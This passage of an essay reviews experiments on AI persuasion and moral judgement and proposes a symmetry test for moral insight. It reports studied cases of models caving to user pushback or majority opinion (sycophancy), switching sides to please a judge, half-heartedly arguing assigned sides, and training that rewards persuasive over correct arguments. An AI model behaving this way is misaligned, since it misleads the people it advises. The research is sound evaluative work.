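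The experiment does show that the models change their answers easily, and this finding doesn't depend on the labels. They changed more than a third of their moral answers because a note said that experts or most people disagreed. When the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first, the rate rose to about 51% in both directions. After seeing a note about what most people had chosen, one model wrote that staying up late to help your boss is morally acceptable because it is common. An instruction not to conform to outside opinion lowered the rate to about 17%, again in both directions.

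The experiment also didn't test moral arguments, because the notes didn't contain any. A model with good moral judgement might reasonably give some weight to expert opinion, and without reasons to examine, it can only weigh that opinion against its own first answer.

### Debating against your own beliefs

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used real arguments on questions without an answer key. The researchers began with 300 moral and opinion questions and kept the 145 on which all four models gave consistent answers when the wording changed. One question was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The four models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They debated each other on both sides of every question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

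All four models had an advantage when defending the side they believed. The paper shows the size of this advantage only in charts. When the debaters took turns to speak, it was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and much larger for GPT-4o. The models also differed greatly in skill. When both sides spoke at once, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini and 61% against Claude.

Yet when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had made for and against its own belief, it tended to prefer the ones against. It judged them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, with a p-value below 0.0001 on each measure. These preferences may still have been small, because the researchers made so many comparisons that even small preferences were significant. On a fourth measure, which argument was less aggressive, a split of 46% to 54% had a p-value of 0.0027. With the same number of comparisons,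 a split of about 55% to 45% would bring the p-value below 0.0001.

Perhaps a model wins more often when defending its own beliefs because sincerity makes it more convincing, as it often does for people. Sincere arguments should then also get better ratings from another model, not worse ones, unless sincerity persuades in some way that the ratings missed. The researchers suggest that defending a view you reject takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to AI systems.

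The judge might also share the debaters' beliefs, since it is also a language model and probably learned from much of the same text. On average, it picked the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time when both sides spoke at once and 77.7% of the time with a single consultant, whichever models were arguing. A judge that relied mostly on its prior beliefs would show this kind of consistency. The researchers told it to be objective, but they did not measure its beliefs before the debates.

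Or the believed side may be the better supported one. Some of the questions are easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. A judge who sides with honesty there is judging well, even though the case for lying is clearer and cites more evidence. This explanation fits the 84.5% as well as the previous one.

To test whether sincerity helps, you could use questions on which the debaters disagree and see whether a side does better when its defender believes in it. To test the effect of the judge's opinions, you could repeat the debates with a judge who holds the opposite view. If the winner changes, the judge's opinion probably decided the outcome. But if every judge and debater shares a belief, these comparisons can't show whether that belief is an insight or a prejudice.

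The researchers also let the models choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side when the judge was described as likely to disagree with their belief, but rarely switched without such a description. Such switching lowers *q*, the chance that a speaker picks the true side, whenever the listener is wrong.

### Giving the debaters a personality

AI debaters with different personalities reach different verdicts and differ in how readily they come to agree. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate who was to blame in 131 everyday disputes that had divided people evenly. The researchers gave each debater an invented age, gender, country, social class, political outlook and personality, and paired characters who disagreed.

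Politics and personality made the most difference. Characters on the libertarian left put the least blame on the person telling the story, and those on the authoritarian right put the most. Characters who were low in openness or agreeableness had more trouble reaching agreement. The more open characters may have been recognising good arguments or just giving way.

The debaters usually ended more confident than they began, whether or not they had changed their minds. So an AI judge's confidence after hearing both sides isn't good evidence that the better side won.

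The researchers also asked some of these characters to imagine being one of the people in the dispute, without changing its facts. On a scale from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the other person is), GPT-4o's characters averaged 2.72 as outsiders, 3.30 when they imagined being the narrator, and 1.82 when they imagined being the other person.

### Telling the same story differently

A judge that responds to arguments should reach the same verdict however someone writes up the facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault.

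Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, no more than changed when the models judged an identical post again. But rewriting the narration without changing the conflict changed 24.3%.

Point of view, which the paper gives as the cause, can't be the whole explanation. One of the two rewritten versions kept the first person of the original posts. It mainly removed the forum's slang and ended by asking "Am I at fault?", yet it changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from removing the forum's usual style, along with the different instructions the models received for each format.

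In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who gets anxious after drinking caffeine, asks for a cup of Earl Grey, and the narrator tries to talk her out of it. At first, three of the four models said nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed the narrator. This kind of self-defence also backfired slightly on average.

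Such a change isn't always a mistake, because the judge might learn something about the narrator's attitude from the new sentence. Changes that come from the instructions alone are harder to defend. On unedited posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain their verdict before giving it instead of after. Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Models designed to reason at length before answering were not much steadier, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

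These changes in verdict leaned one way, so they would not cancel out in a large symmetry test as random changes mostly would. Across all the variations in the instructions, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 went the other way. Much of this shift came from removing the instructions altogether, after which the models mostly gave supportive advice. In a debate, an advocate defending the narrator could gain a large advantage from how the researchers set up the task.

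### Bad smells and pleasant picnics

Some experiments have found that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems for similar effects by placing short passages before moral questions. Some passages were pleasant (a picnic), some neutral (getting ready for work) and some unpleasant (a foul smell). Pictures had effects similar to those of the passages, but weaker.

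On difficult dilemmas, the passages changed the probability that a model would choose a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On easy questions, unpleasant passages made Llama-3.2-3B about 30 points less likely to choose the action that followed ordinary moral rules. Most of that drop came from having any text before the question, because no model was more than about 9 points less likely to choose that action after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones.

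Another small model, Gemma-3-4B, did respond strongly to the unpleasantness. When it judged other people's everyday behaviour, it was 53 points more likely to call an action wrong after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and made some of them more sensitive.

Three of the four main models in these experiments were very small, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, showed smaller effects. Larger models weren't always steadier than smaller ones from the same family, so size alone may not solve the problem. An advocate for either side could win before a judge like Gemma by describing something disgusting.

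### Newer models as judges of hard cases

Most of the models in these moral experiments are now well behind the best ones. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested several more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Their questions were legal rather than moral, but they chose 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed, so there were no agreed correct answers either.

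Four AI advocates of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides of each case. An AI judge then read one argument for each side, each by a different advocate. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so a judge that ignored the advocates' skill should pick each advocate about half the time. When the three newer models were judges, the better advocate in the most uneven pairing won between 66% and 79% of the time. Across all the judges, the range was 63% to 91%.

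A judge can reasonably be swayed by the better advocate, who may raise a point the judge had missed. To test whether this explained the difference, Suttle and Lillis gave all the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. This should have helped the weaker ones catch up, but it had little effect. Presentation may therefore matter as well as content, though the evidence is weak.

The leading models were more consistent than the others but still had some of the same problems. In a follow-up that replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversing the order of the two sides changed 11% to 18% of their verdicts.

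In another test, the models first judged each case without seeing any arguments, then saw only an argument for the other side. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts in 6% to 19% of trials, depending on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% to 18% of trials when the argument was part of a fresh question, but in 55% to 66% when a user presented the same kind of argument as a reply to Claude's verdict. The user's disagreement seems to have influenced Claude far more than the argument did.

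With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano, a small model, favoured neither advocate largely because it couldn't tell their arguments apart. The advocates' skill affected its verdicts less than those of any other judge, but reversing the order of the two sides changed 58% of its verdicts, and hearing only the opposing argument changed 82%. If an AI judge splits its verdicts evenly on whether it is wrong to eat meat, it could therefore have found the two cases equally strong, or it could be choosing almost at random.

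## Does being right help in a moral argument?

Being right probably helps in a moral argument when the wrong side relies on a false fact, or on a view that clashes with the listener's other convictions. There is much less reason to expect being right to help when two basic moral intuitions conflict.

A skilled opponent is the easiest to provide of the four conditions that let the truth win factual debates, since a second copy of the same AI model can argue the other side. Moral arguments also break into parts fairly easily. The case against eating pork might depend on how farms keep pigs, whether the pigs suffer, and whether our enjoyment of bacon can justify that suffering. A judge can look up the first and read research on the second, but has nothing to check the third against. Judges may also share a bias, since most people like meat and nearly everyone would rather keep their money than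 give it away.

### Arguments that run backwards

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Anyone who is sure that the conclusion is false can therefore infer that at least one premise is false. Philosophers say that "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens", after the Latin names for the two directions of reasoning. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an online essay about the saying, applies it to meat. If it is wrong to eat dogs because they are intelligent and can suffer, it seems wrong to eat pigs too. You could respond by giving up pork, or by deciding that there is nothing wrong with eating dogs.

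The same thing can happen to the best-known argument in modern ethics. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. You ought to save the child, even if it ruins your clothes.
2. There is no important moral difference between this child and a child abroad whose life you could save by giving up some luxuries.
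3. So you ought to give up the luxuries and donate the money.

But if you feel sure that you may spend your money on luxuries, you can keep the first claim, reject the third, and conclude that the two children must differ in some important way, even if you can't say how.

You could also keep the second claim and give up the first. Few people would do this with a drowning child, but a commentator quoted in the essay does it with birds caught in an oil spill. If you would pay $3 to clean one bird in front of you, it seems you should pay more to clean thousands of birds far away. But if you would pay nothing for the thousands, you might conclude that you shouldn't pay $3 for the one. The commentator calls this "shut up and divide".

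You can't consistently accept the first two claims and reject the third, but which belief you should give up depends on how sure you were of each. Suppose you and your neighbour are both 99% sure of the first claim and 80% sure of the second. You put the chance that you ought to donate at 30%, and your neighbour puts it at 5%. Until now, neither of you had seen any connection between the three claims, so we can treat them as independent.

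The argument rules out one combination, in which the first two claims are true and the third is false. You had given that combination a probability of 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 55%, and your neighbour had given it about 75%. Each of you now has to remove it and scale up the probabilities of the remaining combinations until they add up to 100%.

| Claim | You, before | You, after | Neighbour, before | Neighbour, after |
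|---|---|---|---|---|
| You ought to save the child in the pond | 99% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| The child abroad is no different | 80% | 55% | 80% | 19% |
| You ought to donate | 30% | 67% | 5% | 20% |

You now think you probably ought to donate, while your neighbour thinks the child abroad probably is different. Neither of you has made a mistake. If the advocate had run the argument backwards, you would each have reached the same view you hold now, because the argument rules out the same combination in either direction. With perfectly logical listeners, a symmetry test on this argument would therefore measure only their initial intuitions.

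A firm intuition can be false. In 1800, a slaveholder might have been more certain that slavery was permissible than that all people are equal. If so, an argument for abolition based on equality would mostly have led him to doubt equality.

The same choice arises in mathematics. The essay quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers on what follows from assuming that certain equations have solutions. If x² = 2 has a solution that is a fraction, some whole number must be both odd and even, so mathematicians reject the assumption. If x² = −1 has a solution, it must be a number that is neither positive, negative nor zero. That also sounds absurd, but mathematicians accepted it and called the number *i*. In such cases, the essay recommends looking for more evidence outside the argument. For moral questions, the main possible sources are the listener's other beliefs, the facts, and the history of moral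 change.

### Pressure to be consistent

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argues that reasoning itself leads people to expand their moral concern. To defend your conduct to your neighbours, you need a reason they could accept too, and "it benefits me" won't persuade them. The reason you give may turn out to apply to people outside your group, and perhaps to animals.

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a more everyday process they call consistency reasoning. For example, a friend points out that you condemn dog fighting but buy meat from factory farms. You then have to find an important difference between the two or change your mind about one of them.

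The pressure to be consistent could favour the truth, because true claims never contradict each other. Suppose ten of your firm moral beliefs bear on some question, and eight of them are true. The right answer can clash with only the two false beliefs, but a wrong answer could clash with any of the ten, so its advocate may have to talk you out of more beliefs. But if only two of the ten are true, the right answer could clash with the other eight, and that pressure may well push you further from the truth.

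Consistency helps people whose firm beliefs are already mostly right. It can also make a moral outlook harsher, as when someone who eats meat decides that eating dogs is fine too. And deciding which cases are alike takes moral judgement, because logic alone can't establish that there is no important difference between your own tribe and the next one.

Almost everyone has some inconsistent moral beliefs. A capable AI system assigned to either side of an argument could exploit this by picking out the inconsistencies that are easiest to resolve in that side's favour.

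### False facts behind moral views

The philosopher John Locke wrote a famous defence of religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists, because he thought "promises, covenants, and oaths" could have no hold on them. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses Locke to show that even great reformers rarely get far ahead of their culture. The example also shows that a moral view can depend on a factual claim that an opponent could refute, in this case that atheists break their promises more often than other people. Huemer also mentions that people partly justified denying women the vote by claiming that women were inferior.

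If wrong moral views depend on false facts more often than right ones do, the advantage truth has in factual debates will carry over to moral ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 arguments for wrong moral conclusions rely on a false fact, compared with 20 out of 100 arguments for right ones. If a good opponent exposes 80% of the false facts, 52 of the wrong arguments and 84 of the right ones will survive. Starting from even odds, the conclusion of a surviving argument is then about 62% likely to be right.

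Nobody has measured the real numbers, and the advantage might be small for several reasons. People who lose one justification often find another. Campaigners for a good cause may exaggerate. The conspiracy experiments showed that an AI system can mislead people quite effectively with accurate claims. The method also can't help once both sides agree on the facts. Singer's opponents can accept that a charity saves lives and still deny that they have to donate to it.

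### Centuries of moral change

Being right may give only a slight advantage, which takes centuries to show. Huemer argues that something like this has happened. He thinks societies have been converging on broadly liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless coercion and violence.

His evidence covers many kinds of behaviour. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Torture used to be a normal way to investigate crimes, but most of the world has abolished it. Aristotle, who believed that justice is naturally stronger in argument, treated the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting. Slavery is now illegal in every country. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, and about half are now.

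Huemer thinks these changes happened too quickly for genetic evolution to explain them and fit together too well to be a coincidence. In his view, the simplest explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually recognised this. He suggests that at any time, some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's moral errors. These reformers tend to be more rational than defenders of the status quo, so they "come across better" in debate. They are also more likely to be writers, professors or leaders, whom others listen to. Once they have moved society a little, the next generation of reformers can start from there.

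But this advantage might disappear in a persuasion symmetry test, where the same advocate argues both sides. Both of Huemer's reasons are about who argues for reform. If clear thinkers usually choose the right side and are also better at arguing, the right side can win even when its case is no easier to make. Then *q*, the chance that a speaker picks the true side, would be high, but *a* could still equal *b*.

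It is also unclear whether moral truth had anything to do with the changes. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, attributes them to self-interest and empathy. Most people don't want powerful people to abuse them, so they push back when they can. Cofnas cites evidence that early hunter-gatherers overthrew domineering males and enforced equality, at least among adult men. Farming brought back hierarchies, and these were much harder to overthrow because rulers now had armies. As societies became richer and less violent, people found it easier to empathise with others, which made them more liberal still.

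If Cofnas is right, liberal values would have spread whether or not they were true, so their spread has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He concludes that the convergence by itself supports neither side.

Societies also influenced one another, so they do not provide independent evidence. They traded, copied each other's laws and lived through the same world wars. After the Second World War, governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together. Campaigns on different issues also borrowed from each other, which makes it less surprising that they moved in the same direction.

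Economic change probably also mattered. People had argued against slavery long before abolition succeeded. One explanation for the delay is that employers first needed an alternative, which wage labour provided. Huemer calls economic explanations of abolition speculative, and points out that they don't explain why women got the vote or why war lost its glamour.

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that Cofnas's explanation has a gap. It may be wrong to assume that self-interest can't lead people towards moral truth. If moral truths are about the rules everyone could reasonably agree to live under, then millions of people pushing back against rules that harm them might be a fairly good way to find those truths. Empathy could also help, since it can make people notice other people's pain. Cofnas replies that natural selection fully explains why we empathise,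 without any appeal to moral truth.

### Evolution, gut reactions and disagreement

The philosopher Sharon Street made the best-known version of this evolutionary argument in 2006. Natural selection shaped our basic values, such as the feeling that we should look after our own children first, because ancestors with those values left more descendants. If moral truths exist independently of us, natural selection didn't favour values for matching them, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours did.

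Suppose an AI system persuades far more people when it argues that parents should put their own children first than when it argues that they shouldn't. On Street's account, we should expect this result whether or not the claim is true, because evolution has disposed people to favor their own children. Recruiting more human judges wouldn't remove this bias, since they all have roughly the same evolutionary history. AI judges learned from human writing and may well have picked up the same bias.

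Huemer replies that liberal values don't look like products of evolution. The idea that strangers matter as much as your own group goes against the biases we would expect evolution and tribal culture to produce. He welcomes evolutionary explanations of illiberal beliefs, because they make the liberal ones look more trustworthy. He also points out that mathematical facts don't cause anything, yet we know some of them, so moral knowledge could be possible too. The comparison with mathematics is better evidence that moral knowledge is possible than that we have any. Mathematicians usually come to agree about a proof, which is some sign that their methods work.

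Moral arguments may also hardly affect people's judgements at all. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements mostly come from gut reactions, and that people usually think up reasons afterwards to justify them. If that is right, the quality of an argument can't matter much, which would fit the finding that giving good reasons for selfish moral advice persuaded people little or no better than giving no reasons. Haidt does allow that people can change each other's gut reactions, but both sides of an argument can do this. One advocate might get you to picture a sow in a crate, and another might get you to picture a farming family losing its livelihood.

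Professional philosophers spend years on moral arguments, so they should be the best test of whether the good ones win. David Chalmers has argued that philosophers have converged on the big questions of their field much less than scientists have on theirs. He suggests this is partly because opponents of a philosophical argument can usually reject one of its premises without giving up much, as Singer's opponents do.

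Philosophers disagree more than you would expect if being right gave a large advantage. But they look more divided than they are because they concentrate on open questions and don't publish articles on whether slavery is wrong. Philosophers who write about meat also widely agree that most North Americans would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat, though they disagree about whether doing so is a duty.

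### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Two experiments tested whether that argument changes what people buy. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided students in four large philosophy classes in California into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an optional short film. The other group did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity.

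The researchers disagreed about what would happen. Singer and Cokelet predicted that students would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, and he expected no detectable change.

The researchers then obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the group that had studied charity. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Only one student seemed to have become a vegetarian, so the drop came mainly from many people cutting down a little.

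A separate test found no effect. The researchers gave all the students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only a third of the vouchers were used. In each group, 10% of the students who used them chose a meal without meat.

All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students might have been following their example. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tested this with new classes. The share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, while a comparison group stayed at about 30%. The drop was similar whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian. Half of the students saw a film with footage from factory farms. The film did not affect how far their opinions moved, but it may have affected what they bought, since meat purchases fell to 21% among those who saw it and 25% among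 those who did not.

These results count against the strongest reading of Haidt, that moral arguments only justify decisions people have already made. They don't show that the argument itself caused the change. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that emotion, the opinions of other students or facts about farms could also explain it. What students said about the ethics of meat was only weakly related to what they bought. The effect may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment that taught students in economics classes about meat's effects on the climate and on health. Meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly their earlier level by the end of the year.

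The results also don't show that the right side has an advantage, because no group read an article defending meat, though teaching assistants were free to raise points on both sides. The researchers chose the topic partly because they expected any change to go in one direction. A symmetry test would need another group of students to read the best available defence of eating meat. If meat then rose from 52% to 59% of their purchases, the two arguments would be equally persuasive. If it didn't change, the argument against meat might be stronger, or students might have heard the case for meat all their lives.

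Students in the charity group, who had read Singer's argument against spending on luxuries, were less inclined to cut back on luxuries than students who had read about meat. Their average agreement was −0.33 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.04. The researchers suggest that the argument may have backfired, or that Singer's broad idea of a luxury, which includes restaurant meals, made students realise how much they would have to give up. If so, some of them may have rejected his conclusion and decided that one of his premises must be wrong.

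### What would a moral symmetry test measure?

Suppose someone did run the full test, and the case against eating meat persuaded 60% of listeners while the case for it persuaded 45%. The meaning of that result would depend partly on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what could make them true.

According to moral realism, moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. The test would then be like a factual one with a missing answer key. The 15-point gap might come from a truth advantage or from a bias that most listeners share. Realists can treat the gap as evidence only if they have some other reason to think these listeners tend to recognise moral truth.

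Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and reasoning carefully. Street holds a view of this kind, so she doesn't take her evolutionary argument to show that nothing is right or wrong. For a constructivist, the test could come quite close to measuring moral truth if the listeners met those conditions. A student who has just spent ten minutes listening to a flattering chatbot probably doesn't meet them. Someone also has to decide which kinds of influence to exclude, which may itself be a moral decision.

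Relativists think that a moral claim can be true by the standards of one group and false by those of another. For them, the test measures how well each conclusion fits the standards of the people who took part, and averaging over different groups could be misleading. For example, the case against eating meat might persuade 80% of people in one town and 40% in another, while the case for eating it persuades 40% in the first town and 80% in the second. If the towns are the same size, each case persuades 60% overall, so the result would look symmetrical even though the towns strongly favoured opposite sides.

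According to expressivism, calling something wrong mainly expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. If so, the test measures how easily arguments can change people's attitudes. Expressivists can still criticise a persuasive argument for making false factual claims or for being inconsistent. Many also accept that some moral claims are true, but they think saying "it's true that cruelty is wrong" is just another way to condemn cruelty. On this view, someone who called the 15-point gap a truth advantage would be taking a side on eating meat.

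### AI that means well

An AI system could mislead people about ethics while sincerely trying to help, if it reached a mistaken conclusion and argued for it better than anyone could argue back. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. If so, such a mistake could be very harmful, particularly if millions of people had taken the same advice.

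Ordinary training methods could make such mistakes more likely. Suppose a developer asks an AI system for moral arguments, has philosophers grade them, and trains the system to get higher grades. The system will learn to write arguments that philosophers find convincing. If philosophers are about as easy to convince of wrong conclusions as right ones, the training will make it better at defending both. The developer could penalise the system for convincing people of false claims, but only where someone knows the answer, and what the system learns from this might not carry over to ethics.

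Dai's preferred solutions include understanding metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works, well enough for an AI system to distinguish between "good arguments and merely persuasive arguments". In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more optimistic. He thought overseers could ask AI systems to help solve the problem and, in the meantime, to hold off on questions that might corrupt people's values. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is a branch of philosophy, so a system that is bad at philosophy won't be much help with it. Shah wasn't convinced that AI would be so bad at philosophy, because humans are only just capable of it, which may leave a lot of room for improvement.

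The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is also fairly hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a piece for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he expects AI to get closer than humans do. He argues that we already know some philosophical truths even though evolution selected us only to survive and reproduce, so systems deliberately trained to do philosophy should be able to do better.

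One of his proposals is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The improved systems would then grade the next ones, and so on. This requires people to recognise better philosophy than they can write, which they seem able to do up to a point. But if the first graders mistake persuasive arguments for good ones, they could pass that mistake on to every later system. In a podcast discussion with Adelstein published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

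Another proposal, which Adelstein credits to Carl Shulman, avoids relying on philosophers' impressions. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, then put ethical questions to the ones that did best on questions with known answers. Adelstein calls this arguably the most promising plan, but admits that good reasoning may not be enough if a system starts with the wrong moral intuitions. A system could predict elections and medical trials well and still start from your neighbour's 5%, rather than your 30%, when it considers Singer's pond.

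## How could a symmetry test for moral insight be built?

The protocol below is a proposal that combines methods from experiments on conspiracy theories, AI debates and moral dilemmas. None of the experiments described so far includes every part of it.

### The protocol

Suppose a team wants to test an AI advocate on the claim that it is wrong to buy pork from factory farms.

1. Write down the claim and its exact denial, here that buying the pork is not wrong. Add other disputed moral claims, some moral claims that nearly everyone agrees about, and some factual claims with known answers. Put them all through the same steps.
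2. Ask listeners how far they agree with the claim, from 0 to 100, and how confident they are. Keep those who answer between 25 and 75, and don't show the advocate their answers.
3. Decide at random whether each listener hears the case for the claim or the case against it. Have a third group spend the same time describing their own views to an AI system that doesn't argue.
4. Give the advocate identical instructions for both sides except for the conclusion, with the same time, length limit and number of drafts. Allow only accurate claims, and check them.
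5. Measure listeners' views straight after the conversation and again a few weeks later, using both the original claim and related cases they haven't seen.
6. At the later session, let a second copy of the AI system reply to the case each listener heard, then measure their views a last time.

Steps 2 to 4 mostly follow the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. The delayed measurement follows Lyu and colleagues, who compared a rule-based model with a consequence-based one. Their study is the closest existing moral experiment to this test.

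The reply comes last so that researchers can measure how long the first argument's effect lasts by itself. Both groups need a reply. In their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues corrected only the people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory, but in the fourth they gave both groups a second conversation.

The delay also creates a risk that people who heard the case for pork will be less willing to come back, which would make the two groups no longer comparable. Costello and colleagues found no difference in dropout between their groups, but their participants finished in one sitting.

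### When one side starts ahead

Listeners near the middle of the scale have about as much room to move up as down. They may still shift in one direction without hearing any argument, because ten minutes of thinking about pigs could make people uneasy about eating pork.

The group that only describes its own views shows how much opinion changes without an argument. Suppose the case against pork moves listeners 12 points towards thinking it wrong, and the case for pork moves them 6 points the other way. If the group that only described its own views also moved 3 points towards thinking pork wrong, each argument had an effect of 9 points, even though the first appeared twice as strong. Costello and colleagues left out a comparison group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. Those experiments wouldn't reveal a change in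 opinion caused by thinking about the topic itself.

AI judges need a similar comparison, since they sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures the effect of a user's pushback by taking how often the model changes its answer and subtracting how often it does so when only the pushback is deleted from the prompt. It also found that pressure shifted answers to yes-or-no questions towards "no". Half the judges should therefore say whether buying the pork is wrong, and the other half whether it is permissible.

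Choosing undecided listeners also limits what the team can conclude. People who have thought hard about the ethics of eating meat have often made up their minds, so the test would leave out many of the best-informed judges.

### When the advocate doesn't really try

An AI system may refuse to argue one side, or appear to accept the task and then do something else. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on fifteen models. One test asked for paragraphs that would convince another AI model of a false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim. When it did support the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its overall score was low because it was often unwilling to argue for the claim, although it was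 one of the more persuasive models when it did.

The team could count refusals as failures, which shows how the system behaves in ordinary use, or leave them out, which shows how well it argues when it complies. Leaving them out can bias the comparison, because if the model mostly refuses to defend the hardest claims, only the easier ones remain on that side. To address this, Costello and colleagues checked whether the model would also have followed the opposite instruction, and compared only conversations in which it would have promoted the theory. Under the accuracy rule, promotion was still about 3 points weaker than debunking.

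Half-hearted arguments are harder to spot than refusals. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts, in which a model gets two requests for the same kind of help, from opposing political perspectives. Another model then compares the two responses for depth and strength of evidence, and checks for refusals and caveats such as "however". Across 1,350 pairs, even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

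A symmetry test could use most of this method, but it shouldn't require equally strong evidence. If one side of the pork question has better evidence, forcing the two cases to be equally good would remove the advantage the team wants to measure. The team should equalise the effort that goes into each side's arguments and let their quality differ.

An advocate that already has an opinion may not argue both sides equally hard, even when given equal instructions for each. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) identified models' opinions by asking each question five times and then rewording it. The test's designers could do the same, then choose two advocates with opposite opinions and have each argue both sides.

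An advocate can also dodge its assignment by defending a weaker claim. Told to argue that factory-farmed pork is fine, it might talk about pigs on small farms. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues worried that debaters trained to be truthful would say the same thing in different words, so they made each one keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side.

### The last word

When the debaters in the 2025 experiments took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. In an ordinary debate, the team can avoid this by having both sides write at the same time and reversing the order in which the arguments appear for half the judges.

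That won't work for the last step of the protocol, where the reply has to come second. But the reply comes second in both groups, so the team can compare how much of each original shift remains. Suppose both cases moved listeners 20 points, and after the replies the shift against pork falls to 12 points and the shift in favour falls to 4. The first measurement would have looked symmetrical, although the case against pork held up much better.

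The team should check the reply as carefully as the original argument. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one critic routinely produced invented quotations or false claims that its opponent had misread the question. The reply also serves as a debriefing, since participants should not leave having heard only the side they were randomly assigned.

### Respectable answers

Listeners may say what sounds decent and hide their real opinion. If opposing pork sounds more respectable than defending it, the case against pork will seem more persuasive than it is.

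One way round this is to hide each person's answer. The listener sees two statements, such as "Buying factory-farmed pork is wrong" and "My mother's birthday falls between 1 January and 14 March", and says only whether both have the same answer. Nobody can tell from this what any one person thinks. But about 20% of birthdays fall in that period, so if a share *x* of listeners think buying the pork is wrong, the share whose answers match is:

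0.2*x* + 0.8(1 − *x*)

If 56% say that their answers match, *x* is 40%. In *More than random responding*, a refinement of this method estimated that 48% of people had failed to return something they borrowed, while direct questions gave 39%. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes a survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which 94.5% of people said directly that they washed their hands properly, while the indirect method put the figure at 78.1%. But the random birthdays add noise, so in the pork example the team would need nearly three times as many listeners for the same precision.

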